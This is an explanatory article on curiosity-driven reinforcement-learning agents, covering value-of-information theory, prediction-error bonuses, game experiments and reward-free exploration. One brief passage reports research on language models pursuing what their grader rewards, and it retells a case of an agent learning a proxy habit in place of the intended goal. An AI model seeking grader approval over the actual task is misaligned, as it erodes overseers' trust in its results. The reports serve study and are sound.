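# Curiosity-only reinforcement-learning agents and tests that separate intrinsic from instrumental information-seeking

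## Information as a means and information as an end

A curiosity-only reinforcement-learning agent is a computer program that learns by trial and error without being given a task. Its training reward comes entirely from novelty, surprise or learning. For about 75 years, psychologists have studied a related behaviour by offering animals, and later people, information that cannot improve any decision, sometimes requiring them to give something up for it. A few researchers have begun to make similar offers to language models.

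Both kinds of work bear on whether an agent seeks information as a means to something else or for its own sake. A driver who checks the traffic wants the information in order to choose a route. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) gives the contrasting example of people who read novels just to find out what becomes of a character they like. Most information-seeking is harder to classify, because the same facts are often both useful and interesting.

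### How a reinforcement-learning agent learns

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions. At each step, the agent's environment is in some state (for a robot in a maze, the robot's position), and the agent picks an action using a rule called its policy. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good that step was. Training aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run.

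A reward now and a reward much later need not count the same, so the usual target is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 at the start, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84, so the agent has a mild reason to reach the reward sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Such an agent would never make an effort to learn anything, because gathering information typically lowers reward now and raises it later.

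Training involves two processes that run at different speeds. In the fast one, the policy takes in the state and produces an action. In the slow one, a learning algorithm uses the record of states, actions and rewards to adjust the policy's parameters, so that actions which led to a high return become more likely. When training ends, the slow process stops, but the policy keeps turning states into actions. In many designs no reward reaches the finished policy, so an engineer could delete the reward function without changing the agent's behavior. Other designs use a reward function when choosing an action. They plan ahead with a model of the environment and take the action with the highest predicted return.

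Any learner of this kind has to explore, because if it always takes the action that looks best so far, it may never find a better one. A crude remedy is to make it act at random a small fraction of the time. This works badly when reward is sparse (zero for almost every state and action), because random actions may never reach the goal. A more directed remedy, which Murphy also describes, is to add a bonus that is large when the agent has rarely tried an action in its current state. This bonus is an intrinsic reward. A game score, or any other signal tied to an externally set task, is an extrinsic reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the common practice of combining the two in a weighted sum. A curiosity-only agent puts all the weight on a bonus for novelty, surprise or learning, which is often the agent's own prediction error.

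### What information is worth to a decision

Decision theorists have a standard way to price information that serves as a means. Take the expected payoff of the best choice one could make after learning, and subtract the expected payoff of the best choice one could make now. If u(a, s) is the payoff of action a when the world is in state s, then the value of learning s exactly is

V = E[maxₐ u(a, s)] − maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

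where E stands for the average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. The only difference between the two terms is the order of operations. On the left one learns the state and then picks the best action for it. On the right one has to pick a single action to cover every state.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and a correct guess wins 10. A guesser who can't see the coin should say heads, which wins 6 on average. Seeing the coin first guarantees 10, so the look is worth 10 − 6 = 4, and a guesser who cares only about average winnings should pay up to that much for it.

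Imperfect information can still be valuable. If a tipster names the right side 80 per cent of the time, whichever way the coin falls, following the tip wins 8 on average instead of 6, so the tip is worth 2. A weaker clue might move the probability of heads up to 0.7 a third of the time and down to 0.55 otherwise. Anyone who sees it knows more about the coin, but heads is still the best guess in both cases, so expected winnings stay at 6 and V = 0. A reduction in uncertainty, which researchers call information gain, is therefore different from instrumental value.

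The value of information also depends on the available choices. *The Value of Information in War*, which credits the theory to Stanford's Ronald Howard in 1966, uses the example of a $500 suit and a 10 per cent chance of heavy rain. Without an umbrella, the expected loss is $50. If an umbrella costs $20, it makes sense to buy one. A perfect forecast would cut the average cost from $20 to $2, so it is worth $18. If umbrellas are free and no trouble to carry, the forecast is worth nothing, since one would take an umbrella anyway.

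If the organiser of the coin game instead pays 10 whatever the player guesses, the look is worth 0, and a player who pays 1 for it ends up with 9. The look also adds nothing to expected winnings when the outcome is uncertain but out of the player's control. If the organiser pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails, whatever the player does, expected winnings are 6 with or without an early look, and paying 1 for it loses 1. Such information is called decision-irrelevant or, in psychology, non-instrumental. Experiments on pigeons, people and language models all use some version of this offer.

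### Three questions inside the word "intrinsic"

"Intrinsic" usually means different things in psychology and machine learning. The psychological usage suggests that an agent values something for its own sake. *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) quotes the founders of self-determination theory, a theory of human motivation, who define intrinsic motivation as doing an activity "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". In machine learning, the word usually describes where the reward signal comes from. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a reward intrinsic if it can be computed from what the agent observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment. A reward can meet this definition even if the agent doesn't value what it rewards for its own sake. *An information-theoretic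 perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) points out that a motivation may be internal in its source and still extrinsic in its "why".

For any curious agent, it helps to distinguish the purpose, the signal and the aim. The purpose is the reason a designer, or evolution, gave the agent its curiosity. The signal is what trains the agent, and the aim is what the trained agent seeks.

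A curiosity drive nearly always has a practical purpose. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004) describe intrinsically motivated behaviour as behaviour that people engage in for its own sake, and add that what people learn this way is essential for solving practical problems later. The two claims are compatible, since a pupil who does mathematics homework because it is interesting may well become better at mathematics than a classmate who does it for the grade, even if improving was not the pupil's aim.

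Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea experimentally. They measured a simulated animal's success by how much food it ate in its lifetime, then searched for the reward function that would lead it to eat the most. The reward did not have to depend on food. In one simulation, the animal lives for 10,000 steps in a small grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, invisible until the animal stands on the same square. Once the animal eats it, a new worm appears at random at the end of one of the other two corridors.

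The candidate rewards combined two terms. The first rewarded the animal for having just eaten. The second gave a reward of 1 − 1/c for an action, where c is the number of steps since the animal last took that action from that state, so an action last taken one step ago gets 0 and one last taken ten steps ago gets 0.9. With only the eating term, the animal ate about 1.1 worms on average across 200 sampled environments. It plans from a model that wrongly predicts food wherever it has found food before, so it gets stuck. An animal moving at random ate 60.5 worms. The best mixture the search found gave neglected actions a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147, and with it the animal ate 408.7 worms.

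So the purpose of the exploration reward in this simulation is food. What about the aim? This particular agent plans afresh at every step and takes the action that its model predicts will bring the most reward. Nothing in that calculation links a neglected corridor to worms. The formula pays for the neglected action whether or not food follows, and it would go on paying if someone removed every worm from the grid. The search kept the exploration reward as a means to food, and in the agent's own planning exploration operates as an end. ("End" here says only what the planning maximises. It implies nothing about experience.)

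Singh and colleagues found something similar in a simulation with boxes. Agents lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000. The best reward function rewarded hungry agents more for opening boxes than for other actions. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening boxes, so they already knew how to get food when it appeared.

Animals may have come by their curiosity in a comparable way, though psychologists once explained it differently. In Clark Hull's drive theory, all motivation derives from needs such as hunger and thirst. An animal would explore because exploring had led to food in the past and had taken on some of the food's appeal. A signal that becomes attractive in this way is called a conditioned reinforcer. According to Singh and colleagues, most psychologists abandoned this account of exploration for two reasons.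 Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to associate exploring with anything else. The opportunity to explore also stays attractive without new pairings, whereas a conditioned reinforcer loses its appeal unless the reward it predicts keeps arriving. This is decent evidence that evolution built in the drive to explore, but it does not show that every attractive signal in an experiment appeals to curiosity. Conditioned reinforcement remains a serious rival explanation for particular results.

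Knowing the purpose of an agent's curiosity does not tell us which intrinsic reward it follows, either. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) distinguish why an agent is curious from what it is curious about. They simulated agents that each followed one of six intrinsic rewards and scored them on three possible purposes. Seeking information gain was, with few exceptions, the best way to discover all the states of an environment and to build an accurate model of it. Seeking novelty was best for visiting all states evenly. How the rewards compared depended heavily on the structure of the environment, so two designers with the same purpose could reasonably choose different rewards.

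The step people most often skip is showing that the training signal has become the agent's aim. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Seeking the coin and running right earned the same reward during training, so the reward could not favour one over the other. An agent trained on a curiosity bonus might likewise come to seek novelty as such, or it might pick up a habit that went along with novelty in its training environments, such as heading for doors. This is less of a worry for an agent like the worm-eater, which uses its reward function whenever it plans, than for a finished policy that no longer receives any reward.

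Højmark and colleagues measure how far a language model's behaviour follows its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Their definition deliberately covers both models that value the grader's approval as an end and models that pursue it to protect some other objective. A test can therefore identify what a system pursues without showing whether the system pursues it as an end.

Some of the same researchers doubt that the distinction is sharp. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, conclude that no hard and fast features separate intrinsic from extrinsic reward signals, which lie on a continuum. According to Singh and colleagues, a reward's place on it depends on how directly the rewarded behaviour bears on evolutionary success. Childhood play bears on that success less directly than sex does, but both only predict it. This seems right as a claim about a drive's purpose,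 but not about the agent's aims, because an animal can eat for the sake of eating, however closely eating is tied to survival. A drive's place on the continuum therefore doesn't determine whether the agent treats its object as a means.

### Why the experimenter makes the information useless

Let V be the instrumental value of a piece of information, and k the most an agent would give up for the knowledge itself. An agent that treats information purely as a means has k = 0 and acquires the information whenever it must give up less than V. An agent that also values knowing for its own sake acquires it whenever it must give up less than V + k. In ordinary life, information is often useful and easy to get, so both agents acquire it, and an observer can't infer k from their choices. A capable enough planner could even gather all the information it needs without a curiosity drive, by working out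 V for itself. The coin game shows a case where the two agents choose differently.

| Offer | Wants information only as a means | Also values it for its own sake |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing helps the guess (V = 4), price 1 | Buys | Buys |
| Knowing helps the guess (V = 4), price 5 | Declines | Buys if k is above 1 |
| Guess makes no difference (V = 0), free | Indifferent | Looks |
| Guess makes no difference (V = 0), price 1 | Declines | Buys if k is above 1 |

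Two motives that usually produce the same behaviour now predict different behaviour, which experimenters call a dissociation. Charging more than V for useful information would also separate them in principle, but the experimenter would have to know V as the subject sees it, which depends on the subject's beliefs about the coin and attitude to risk. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the expected monetary gain from information, which suits a risk-neutral buyer, from measures for risk-sensitive buyers, such as the most a buyer should pay. In the original game, a look turns a gamble into a sure win, so someone who dislikes risk could sensibly pay more than 4 for it, and a payment of 4.50 would not be evidence of curiosity.

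Setting V to zero removes most of this. Someone who pays 1 for a useless look ends up with exactly 1 less, however the coin landed. If they care only about the winnings, no belief about the coin or attitude to risk can make the look worth buying.

It also matters whether the subject has to give up reward to get the information. When the information is free, an agent with no interest in it has no reason to refuse, and might take it half the time, or every time out of habit. Requiring the agent to give up some reward provides a reason to refuse. It also allows a rough estimate of k, since a subject who gives up 1 unit of reward for the look but refuses to give up 2 seems to value it at somewhere between the two. A refusal shows only that k is below the amount required, not that it is zero.

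With animals, the experimenter has to convey all this without words. In the usual design, as Ajuwon and colleagues describe it, the subject repeatedly chooses between two options. Either choice leads to a short delay, perhaps ten seconds, followed by a reward or nothing. One option immediately signals which it will be, and the other leaves the subject uncertain until the delay ends. The signal cannot change the outcome. Some versions penalize the informative option, often by making its reward smaller or less likely.

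A subject that keeps giving up reward to see the signal is not maximising its reward in the task, but Ajuwon and colleagues stress that the reason for its choice is still disputed. The subject may want to resolve its uncertainty, or the signal for "food is coming" may have become attractive as a conditioned reinforcer, with the "no food" signal largely ignored. A person might also misunderstand the offer or expect the knowledge to be useful after the experiment. Ajuwon and colleagues think that a preference for information with no immediate use is probably beneficial in the long run, because it gives an animal a richer picture of its world. That would explain why the preference evolved, and the animal could still want the information for no further reason.

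## Agents trained on curiosity alone

A curiosity-only agent usually has two parts that learn together, a policy and a predictor that forecasts what the agent will observe next. The agent gets a larger reward when the forecast is worse. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) traces the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1991 proposed a reward proportional to prediction error. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) made it work for agents that learn from video-game images, and researchers still test new curiosity bonuses against their version.

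### The prediction-error bonus

At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a frame of a game. An encoder, which is a neural network, compresses the frame into a list of numbers (288 of them in the 2017 design). The policy picks an action. The predictor takes the encoding and the action and forecasts the encoding of the next frame. The game moves on, the encoder compresses the frame that really arrives, and the agent's reward is the squared distance between the two:

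rₜ = (η/2) ‖f(φ(sₜ), aₜ) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Here sₜ is the observation at step t, aₜ is the action, φ is the encoder, f is the predictor, and η is a positive number that sets the scale. The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists.

Suppose the encoder produces only two numbers, η is 2, and the agent goes through a door for the first time. The predictor forecasts (0.2, 0.9), and the actual encoding of the room is (0.5, 0.5). The differences are 0.3 and 0.4, so the reward is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. After the agent has gone through the door many times, the forecast might be (0.4, 0.6). Both differences are now 0.1, so the reward for entering the unchanged room has fallen to 0.02.

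This happens because the learning algorithm changes the predictor to reduce its error and changes the policy to increase the reward, which is that same error. The policy takes the agent to places where the predictor does badly, the predictor trains on what the agent finds there, and the reward in those places falls. The agent then gets more reward by going somewhere else. Pure randomness is an exception because training can't make it predictable, so a noisy TV can keep producing reward forever.

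A curiosity reward shrinks as the agent learns, but the learning algorithm works best when the same behaviour keeps earning the same reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) divide the reward by a running estimate of how much the agent's returns vary, which keeps rewards in a steady range as prediction errors fall. They still regard some instability as unavoidable, because novel things become familiar over time.

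### What the predictor has to predict

Pathak and colleagues argue against having the predictor forecast the next image pixel by pixel, without an encoder. They give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. Nobody can forecast where each leaf will be, so the pixel error stays high and the agent stays curious about the leaves, even though they don't affect it. The researchers suggest that a good encoding should include what the agent controls and anything else that can affect it, such as another driver's car, but leave out the leaves.

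They get such an encoding by training the encoder on a different problem. Another network takes the encodings of two successive frames and predicts which action the agent took between them. The algorithm adjusts the encoder to make these predictions more accurate. Moving leaves don't help predict which button the agent pressed, so the encoder isn't trained to represent them. The resulting numbers are called inverse-dynamics features because the network infers the action from its result. When Pathak and colleagues filled 40 per cent of the agent's view with white noise, an agent using these features still learned to reach a goal in a maze, while a version that predicted pixels struggled.

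An approaching car doesn't help predict the agent's last action either, so the encoder might drop it along with the leaves. Burda and colleagues point out more generally that inverse-dynamics features may leave out important things that the agent can't immediately affect. They compared four encodings and judged them by whether they stay fixed during training, are compact, and keep the information that matters.

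| Encoding | Fixed during training | Compact | Keeps what matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random features | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Autoencoder features | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inverse-dynamics features | No | Yes | Maybe |

Random features come from an encoder whose weights are set at random and never trained. An autoencoder learns to compress an image so that another network can reconstruct it. While an encoder is learning, the features that the predictor has to forecast keep changing, so the reward for a given event can change even if the world and the predictor stay the same.

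Agents that predicted raw pixels did badly in every environment where Burda and colleagues tested them. Autoencoder features did fairly well but were unstable. Random features worked surprisingly well, which the researchers attributed to the features being fixed and the games' graphics being simple. The choice of encoding therefore determines much of what "curiosity" means in a particular agent, and two agents that use the same formula can have high prediction errors for different things.

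### Mario and Doom without a score

Pathak and colleagues trained curiosity-only agents in two games. One was a navigation task in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, with nine rooms joined by corridors. The agent could move forward, left or right, or do nothing, and each episode lasted up to 2,100 steps. An agent acting at random often got stuck against a wall. The curious agent learned to follow corridors and move between rooms, and it many times reached the furthest rooms, which are over 250 steps from its start by the shortest route.

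The other game was *Super Mario Bros.*, in which the player runs and jumps from left to right past enemies and obstacles. With no reward for progress, killing enemies or staying alive, the agent learned to kill and dodge enemies and to cross more than 30 per cent of the first level. It got no further because of a pit 38 per cent of the way through, which takes a particular sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump. An agent that never completes the sequence doesn't see the far side, so its reward gives it no signal that there is anything to explore there.

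The agent's results on other levels show the effect of the fading reward. The researchers ran the policy trained on Level 1 unchanged on Level 3, where it covered an average distance of 319, compared with 711 on Level 1. After further training on Level 3, with curiosity as the only reward, the average fell to 97. The agent kept reaching a spot it could not pass. It had already learned to predict everything before that spot, so its reward was almost zero, and with almost nothing to learn from, the policy slowly degenerated. Pathak and colleagues call this "vaguely analogous to boredom". Further training helped on Level 2, which looks different from Level 1 but has passable obstacles. The average there rose from 32 to 466, slightly above the 456 reached by an agent trained from scratch for longer than both stages combined.

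The researchers also tested the VizDoom agent with a task reward, a single point for finding a vest. When the agent started 350 steps from the vest, a standard learner never found it, and neither did a learner with a pixel-based curiosity bonus. The agent with inverse-dynamics features succeeded in 66 per cent of runs, presumably two out of three, since each method had only three runs. A control experiment on an easier version, with the vest 270 steps away, is more informative. The researchers replaced the curiosity bonus with random numbers from several distributions, and none of the resulting agents reached the vest. To explore well, an agent needs a reward signal that tracks what it has yet to learn, not just frequent rewards.

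### Fifty-four environments

A year later Burda and colleagues, from OpenAI, Berkeley and Edinburgh, ran the same kind of agent on a far larger scale. Their 54 environments included 48 Atari games, a standard set of tests in reinforcement learning. The others were *Super Mario Bros.*, a version of Pong in which the agent controlled both players, two simulated robot tasks and two mazes. The agents learned from small greyscale images, usually with 128 copies of a game running in parallel. The researchers recorded game scores to measure the agents' performance but did not use them in training.

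Agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than random play in 36 of the 48 Atari games (75 per cent), and agents with random features did so in 70 per cent. An appendix gives slightly lower figures, about 71 and 67 per cent, for most of the training process. Random play is a weak baseline, but Burda and colleagues report that in some games the curious agents' scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself.

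In *Super Mario Bros.*, the researchers raised the number of parallel games from 128 to 2,048, and the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Its reward was prediction error, the same as for the 2017 agent that stopped at the pit, but it had about a hundred times as much training and a more stable learning algorithm. The earlier agent's failure therefore mostly reflects how well it could exploit the reward, and is little evidence about the limits of curiosity as a reward.

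The robots are harder to score. In one environment, the agent controlled a paddle and learned to intercept and strike two balls. In another, it controlled a simulated ant with eight joints and developed something like walking. The ant is usually scored by how far it travels along a racetrack, but an agent trained on curiosity alone has no reason to prefer the track's direction.

In ordinary Atari Pong, the agent's opponent is a fixed program. To find out how much the agent's skill depended on that opponent, Burda and colleagues had a curious agent control both paddles. The score was then meaningless, since every point one side won was lost by the other, so they measured episode length instead. The rallies eventually grew so long that the Atari emulator malfunctioned. After a certain number of steps, it began cycling through random background colours and stopped responding to the agent's actions.

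The researchers report that curiosity-driven agents did worse than random play in some games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*. In the appendix, they add that in a few environments an agent seemed to be minimising the score. They suggest that either the score has little to do with exploration in such games or the agent explores them inefficiently. Both explanations predict a low score, so readers can't tell from the published curves which one applies to a particular game.

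### Why the agent must not know that the game is over

A reinforcement-learning environment normally sends a signal when an episode ends, for instance when the player runs out of lives, and the learner counts no reward after that point. Burda and colleagues removed the signal because it can give the agent information about the game's goal. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and loses a life by missing the ball. Even an agent without curiosity will learn to keep the ball in play and get a high score if it receives 1 point for every step it is alive, whatever it does.

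The curiosity bonus is a squared error, so it is never negative, and the agent collects a little reward for as long as it is alive. If the end of the episode cuts off that reward, the agent gains by staying alive even when nothing interesting is happening. For example, with a discount factor γ of 0.99, a constant reward of c per step is worth 100c in total. In a dull game that gives 0.01 per step everywhere, staying alive is therefore worth 1. If the learner counts no reward after death, death is worth 0, so the agent has a reason to survive that is unrelated to what it might discover.

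Without the end-of-episode signal, the agent's return includes rewards from the next game after it dies. Death is then just another transition, "to be avoided only if it is boring", as Burda and colleagues put it. In the dull game, dying no longer lowers the return, because the agent still gets 0.01 per step after restarting. But suppose the agent has reached a new part of the game that gives a reward of 0.1 per step, while the opening, which it has seen thousands of times, gives 0.01. If those rewards stayed constant, dying would cut the return from 10 to 1. In practice the loss would be smaller, because the agent could play its way back. The agents did learn to avoid dying, and the researchers' explanation is that a restart returns them to an area they can already predict.

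Burda and colleagues say that earlier experiments without extrinsic rewards had neglected this point. That casts some doubt on a 2017 finding by Pathak and colleagues, who explained that Mario dodged enemies because the agent needed to reach new parts of the game. If death also stopped the reward, the agent was also being rewarded simply for surviving. The later experiments removed the end-of-episode signal, so they are better evidence that curiosity alone can keep an agent alive.

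### How a score rises as a by-product

*Breakout* also shows how an agent can get better at a game without being rewarded for its score. Each time the ball hits a brick, the brick disappears and the player gains points. As bricks disappear, the remaining pattern becomes more irregular and the ball's path becomes harder to predict. An agent rewarded for prediction error therefore has an incentive to keep hitting bricks, which also raises its score. When it runs out of lives, the wall returns to its original state, which the agent has already learned to predict, so losing gives it little reward.

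Burda and colleagues suggest that novelty and score rise together in so many games because people design games to be explored. A designer leads the player through a series of new situations, each reachable with the skills the last one taught, and awards points along the way. This is plausible for *Super Mario Bros.*, where getting further and seeing new things are nearly the same. However, the explanation was offered after the fact, and the study does not test it, for example by comparing games with environments that nobody designed for play. If it is right, good results on video games overstate how useful curiosity would be in environments without a designer.

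There are more practical reasons to want such agents. Burda and colleagues tested agents in a nine-room maze with a single reward at the far end. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it in any trial, so they had nothing to learn from. Agents that also received a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach the goal every time. Curiosity can also prepare an agent for a later task. Pathak and colleagues trained a VizDoom agent on one map with curiosity alone, then moved it to a map with different walls and textures and rewarded it for finding a vest. It learned faster than an agent that started on the second map with both the curiosity and vest rewards.

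### Newer bonuses

Prediction error one step ahead measures only what an agent has left to learn about the immediate future. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) reward an agent for reaching states whose more distant future is hard to predict. Their method, C-TeC (curiosity-driven exploration via temporal contrastive learning), uses no task reward.

C-TeC uses two encoders, one for the agent's current state and action and the other for a state it reaches later. The learning algorithm samples a moment from the agent's recorded experience and a later one from the same episode, favoring nearer moments. It trains the encoders to place the two encodings close together, and to place the first far from the encodings of future states drawn from elsewhere in the record. The agent's reward is the distance between the encoding of its current state and action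 and the encoding of the state it later reaches. This distance is large when the current state and action give little information about the later state.

In an idealised case where the encoders capture the statistics perfectly, the expected reward comes to

E[r] = H(S | s, a) + E[log p(S)]

where S is the future state, s and a are the present state and action, and p(S) is how common that future state is in the agent's whole record. The first term, the entropy H, measures how spread out the possible futures are. The second is higher when those futures are states the agent has often reached before. C-TeC therefore favours situations that could lead to many different familiar places, and does not simply send the agent wherever it has never been. Reward maps on the project's page, *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Temporal Contrastive Learning*, show the high values lying near the starting point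 early in training and moving outward as the agent explores.

To measure how much each agent explored, the researchers counted the distinct positions reached by the robot's body in two mazes and by a cube in a robot-arm task. They compared C-TeC with a prediction-error method from 2015.

| Environment | C-TeC | Prediction-error method |
|---|---|---|
| Ant robot in a large maze | 2,500 | 849 |
| Humanoid robot in a U-shaped maze | 230 | 31 |
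| Robot arm, positions of the cube | 135,000 | 35,000 |

C-TeC reached these figures with 500 million training steps. With 30 million, it covered 1,119, 102 and 31,150 positions. It also covered more ground than the 2017 curiosity module. With C-TeC, the humanoid learned to escape the U-shaped maze by jumping over the wall, which it did not learn with any of the other methods. Mohamed and colleagues think the advantage may come from C-TeC's reward, which, unlike the 2017 bonus, does not approach zero once the agent has covered its world. Compared with ETD, a 2025 method that rewards an agent for being far in time from the states it has already visited in an episode, C-TeC did about as well in the ant maze, better with the humanoid and worse with the arm.

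More elaborate bonuses are not always better, and the 2017 bonus can even hinder the agent. In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) compared four intrinsic rewards in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds whose layout mostly changes between episodes. They added each bonus to a task reward, so most of their agents are not curiosity-only. But the agent receives the task reward only when it completes the task, so until its first success it is guided almost entirely by the bonus. The time to first success is therefore a fair measure of the bonus's own effect.

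The table gives that time in thousands of steps, averaged over five runs. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. In FourRooms, it only has to find the goal. "Symbols" means the agent receives a code for each object in view, and "images" means it sees a picture.

| Bonus | DoorKey (large), symbols | FourRooms, symbols | DoorKey (small), images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,242 | 25 | 31 |
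| For rarely visited states | 496 | 15 | 93 |
| For prediction error | 1,089 | 89 | 445 |
| For varied actions | 595 | 2,479 | 27 |

Rewarding the agent for rarely visited states worked best with symbols, where counting visits is easy. With images, both that bonus and prediction error made the agent slower than it was with no bonus. Kayal and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of extracting meaningful features from images, so the encoding is again the problem. Results also varied widely. In the large DoorKey, the visit-count bonus had a mean of 496,000 steps and a standard deviation of 550,000. The researchers reused the bonus weights from the symbolic tests in the image tests, which may have disadvantaged some methods.

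The fourth reward they tested pays an agent for developing distinct skills, meaning behaviours that an observer could tell apart by looking at the states they lead to. They first trained this agent for 25 million steps with no task reward. It was the quickest agent to find the goal in FourRooms, after about 2,000 steps, but it never completed the large DoorKey. That task requires taking a key to a door, and an agent can behave in many distinguishable ways without doing so.

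*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 24 intrinsic rewards in a single framework. Each agent explores under its own intrinsic reward while a model of the environment trains on the data it collects. A separate policy then learns a task inside that model, and the task reward does not influence exploration. On 25 tasks that involve controlling simulated bodies, many of the methods matched an agent trained on the task from the start. In Craftax, a survival game that resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft, the best method reached 51 per cent of the task-trained agent's score. Plain prediction error did very well there, while many rewards for even coverage or distinct skills did no better than random exploration. All these scores come from the separate policy, so they measure how useful the curious agent's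 experience was for learning the task.

Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) state in *GameBoyWorlds* that an agent cannot complete harder games, such as *Pokémon* and *The Legend of Zelda* for Nintendo's Game Boy, with curiosity alone. Their agents earn reward for screens unlike any they have seen, but the record of seen screens resets at the start of each episode to keep the reward stable. Agents are therefore rewarded again for the same map in every episode, and they often learned only to travel to one high-reward spot. The researchers got more variety by training several generations of agents, each starting with a record of what earlier generations had seen. A language model then studied the most surprising stretches of play and wrote guides to the games. The guides raised task completion by 22 per cent on some games and lowered it by 30 per cent in the worst case.

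*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* reviews such failures and reaches a similar conclusion. It suggests that agents may need memory and several complementary objectives for their behaviour to keep growing more complex.

### What a good score leaves open

These experiments show that an agent can learn to cross Mario levels, keep up a rally or climb out of a maze without being rewarded for it. Some of these skills carry over to new levels and maps, and an observer who saw only the trained agent play might well assume that it had trained on the score.

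Scores are poor evidence of what an agent pursues. Agents seeking points, unpredictable ball paths or long episodes would all do well at *Breakout*. Pong against the computer comes closer to separating these aims, because a player who wanted to win would finish the rally. Burda and colleagues found that the curious agent's episodes kept getting longer while its score levelled off, and concluded that it was maximising the number of bounces rather than points. Even this doesn't show that the agent was seeking novelty, since its policy may have picked up a habit of returning balls, much as the agent in the coin game learned to run to the right.

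Measures of exploration have the same limitation. C-TeC and ETD covered similar amounts of the ant maze, but Mohamed and colleagues also ran both in a tiny world shaped like a branching tree, where an agent can move to a lower branch or stay put. The C-TeC agent stayed at a fork from which it could still reach several different places. The ETD agent headed for the deepest branch and tried to remain there. Both are curiosity-only agents by any ordinary definition, and counting the places they visited in a larger maze would reveal little about how much their preferences differ.

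The phrase "without rewards", common in this literature, can also mislead, because a curiosity-only agent receives a reward at every step, usually a much denser one than a game score. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out that in curiosity methods in general, an engineered signal still defines what counts as progress. People also choose the encoder, which determines what can surprise the agent, and decide whether the agent stops receiving reward when it dies. What the agent continues to seek after training is a separate question.

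An agent can have a goal even without a designed reward function. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2025), in *A Single Goal Is All You Need*, gave a simulated robot arm a single observation of the goal state, with a block in the right place, and no other guidance. The arm learned to move its gripper, then to push the block, then to pick it up, all before it had first succeeded at the task. Its exploration looks much like a curious agent's, but unlike a curiosity-only agent, it had a goal from the start.

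## Exploring before any goal is given

A curiosity-only agent has no task while it trains, but its designer may have one in mind for later. In the comparison by Keller and colleagues, for example, a separate policy used the curious agents' experience to learn tasks that had played no part in the exploration. Theorists call this arrangement reward-free exploration. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) defined it formally in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* and worked out how much an agent with no goal of its own must explore to prepare for any later task.

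### Explore first, hear the goal later

The environment has S states and A actions, few enough to list, and each episode lasts H steps. In the exploration phase, the agent plays K episodes and records its actions and the states they led to, but the environment gives it no reward. In the planning phase, the agent can no longer act in the environment. It receives a reward function, which assigns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and must compute a policy from the record alone. The policy's expected total reward must be within ε of the best possible, and a better explorer needs fewer episodes to achieve this.

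A delivery robot might explore a new building over a weekend and learn only on Monday which rooms it has to serve, when it can no longer go back to check a corridor it missed. Jin and colleagues prove that in such cases, with high probability, a single record of exploration is good enough for any number of reward functions, even if someone picks each new one after seeing how the agent handled the last. Engineers often revise a reward function many times before it produces the behaviour they want, and Jin and colleagues wanted to avoid the data wasted when a learner starts afresh after each revision.

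### An explorer that runs on invented rewards

Jin and colleagues build their explorer from EULER, an existing algorithm for learning ordinary tasks. For each state s and time step h, the explorer defines a reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. The expected total reward is the probability of being in s at step h, so the policy that maximises it is the one most likely to get there. EULER trains on this reward for a fixed number of episodes and returns the policies it used. The explorer then changes these policies to choose an action at random when they reach s, so that the collected data will cover every action there.

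In a world with 100 states and 10 steps, that makes 1,000 invented rewards. The explorer then pools the resulting policies and, for each further episode, draws one at random and follows it. These last episodes form the record. To plan, the algorithm counts the transitions in this record. If an action in some state led to a particular next state 30 times out of 120, it estimates the probability at 0.25. With such an estimate for every state, action and step, any standard planning method can find a good policy for whatever reward function is given later.

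Some states are hard to reach whatever the agent does, and no reasonable amount of exploration would teach it much about them. Jin and colleagues handle this by calling a state s at step h δ-significant if some policy reaches it with probability at least δ:

max_π P_h^π(s) ≥ δ

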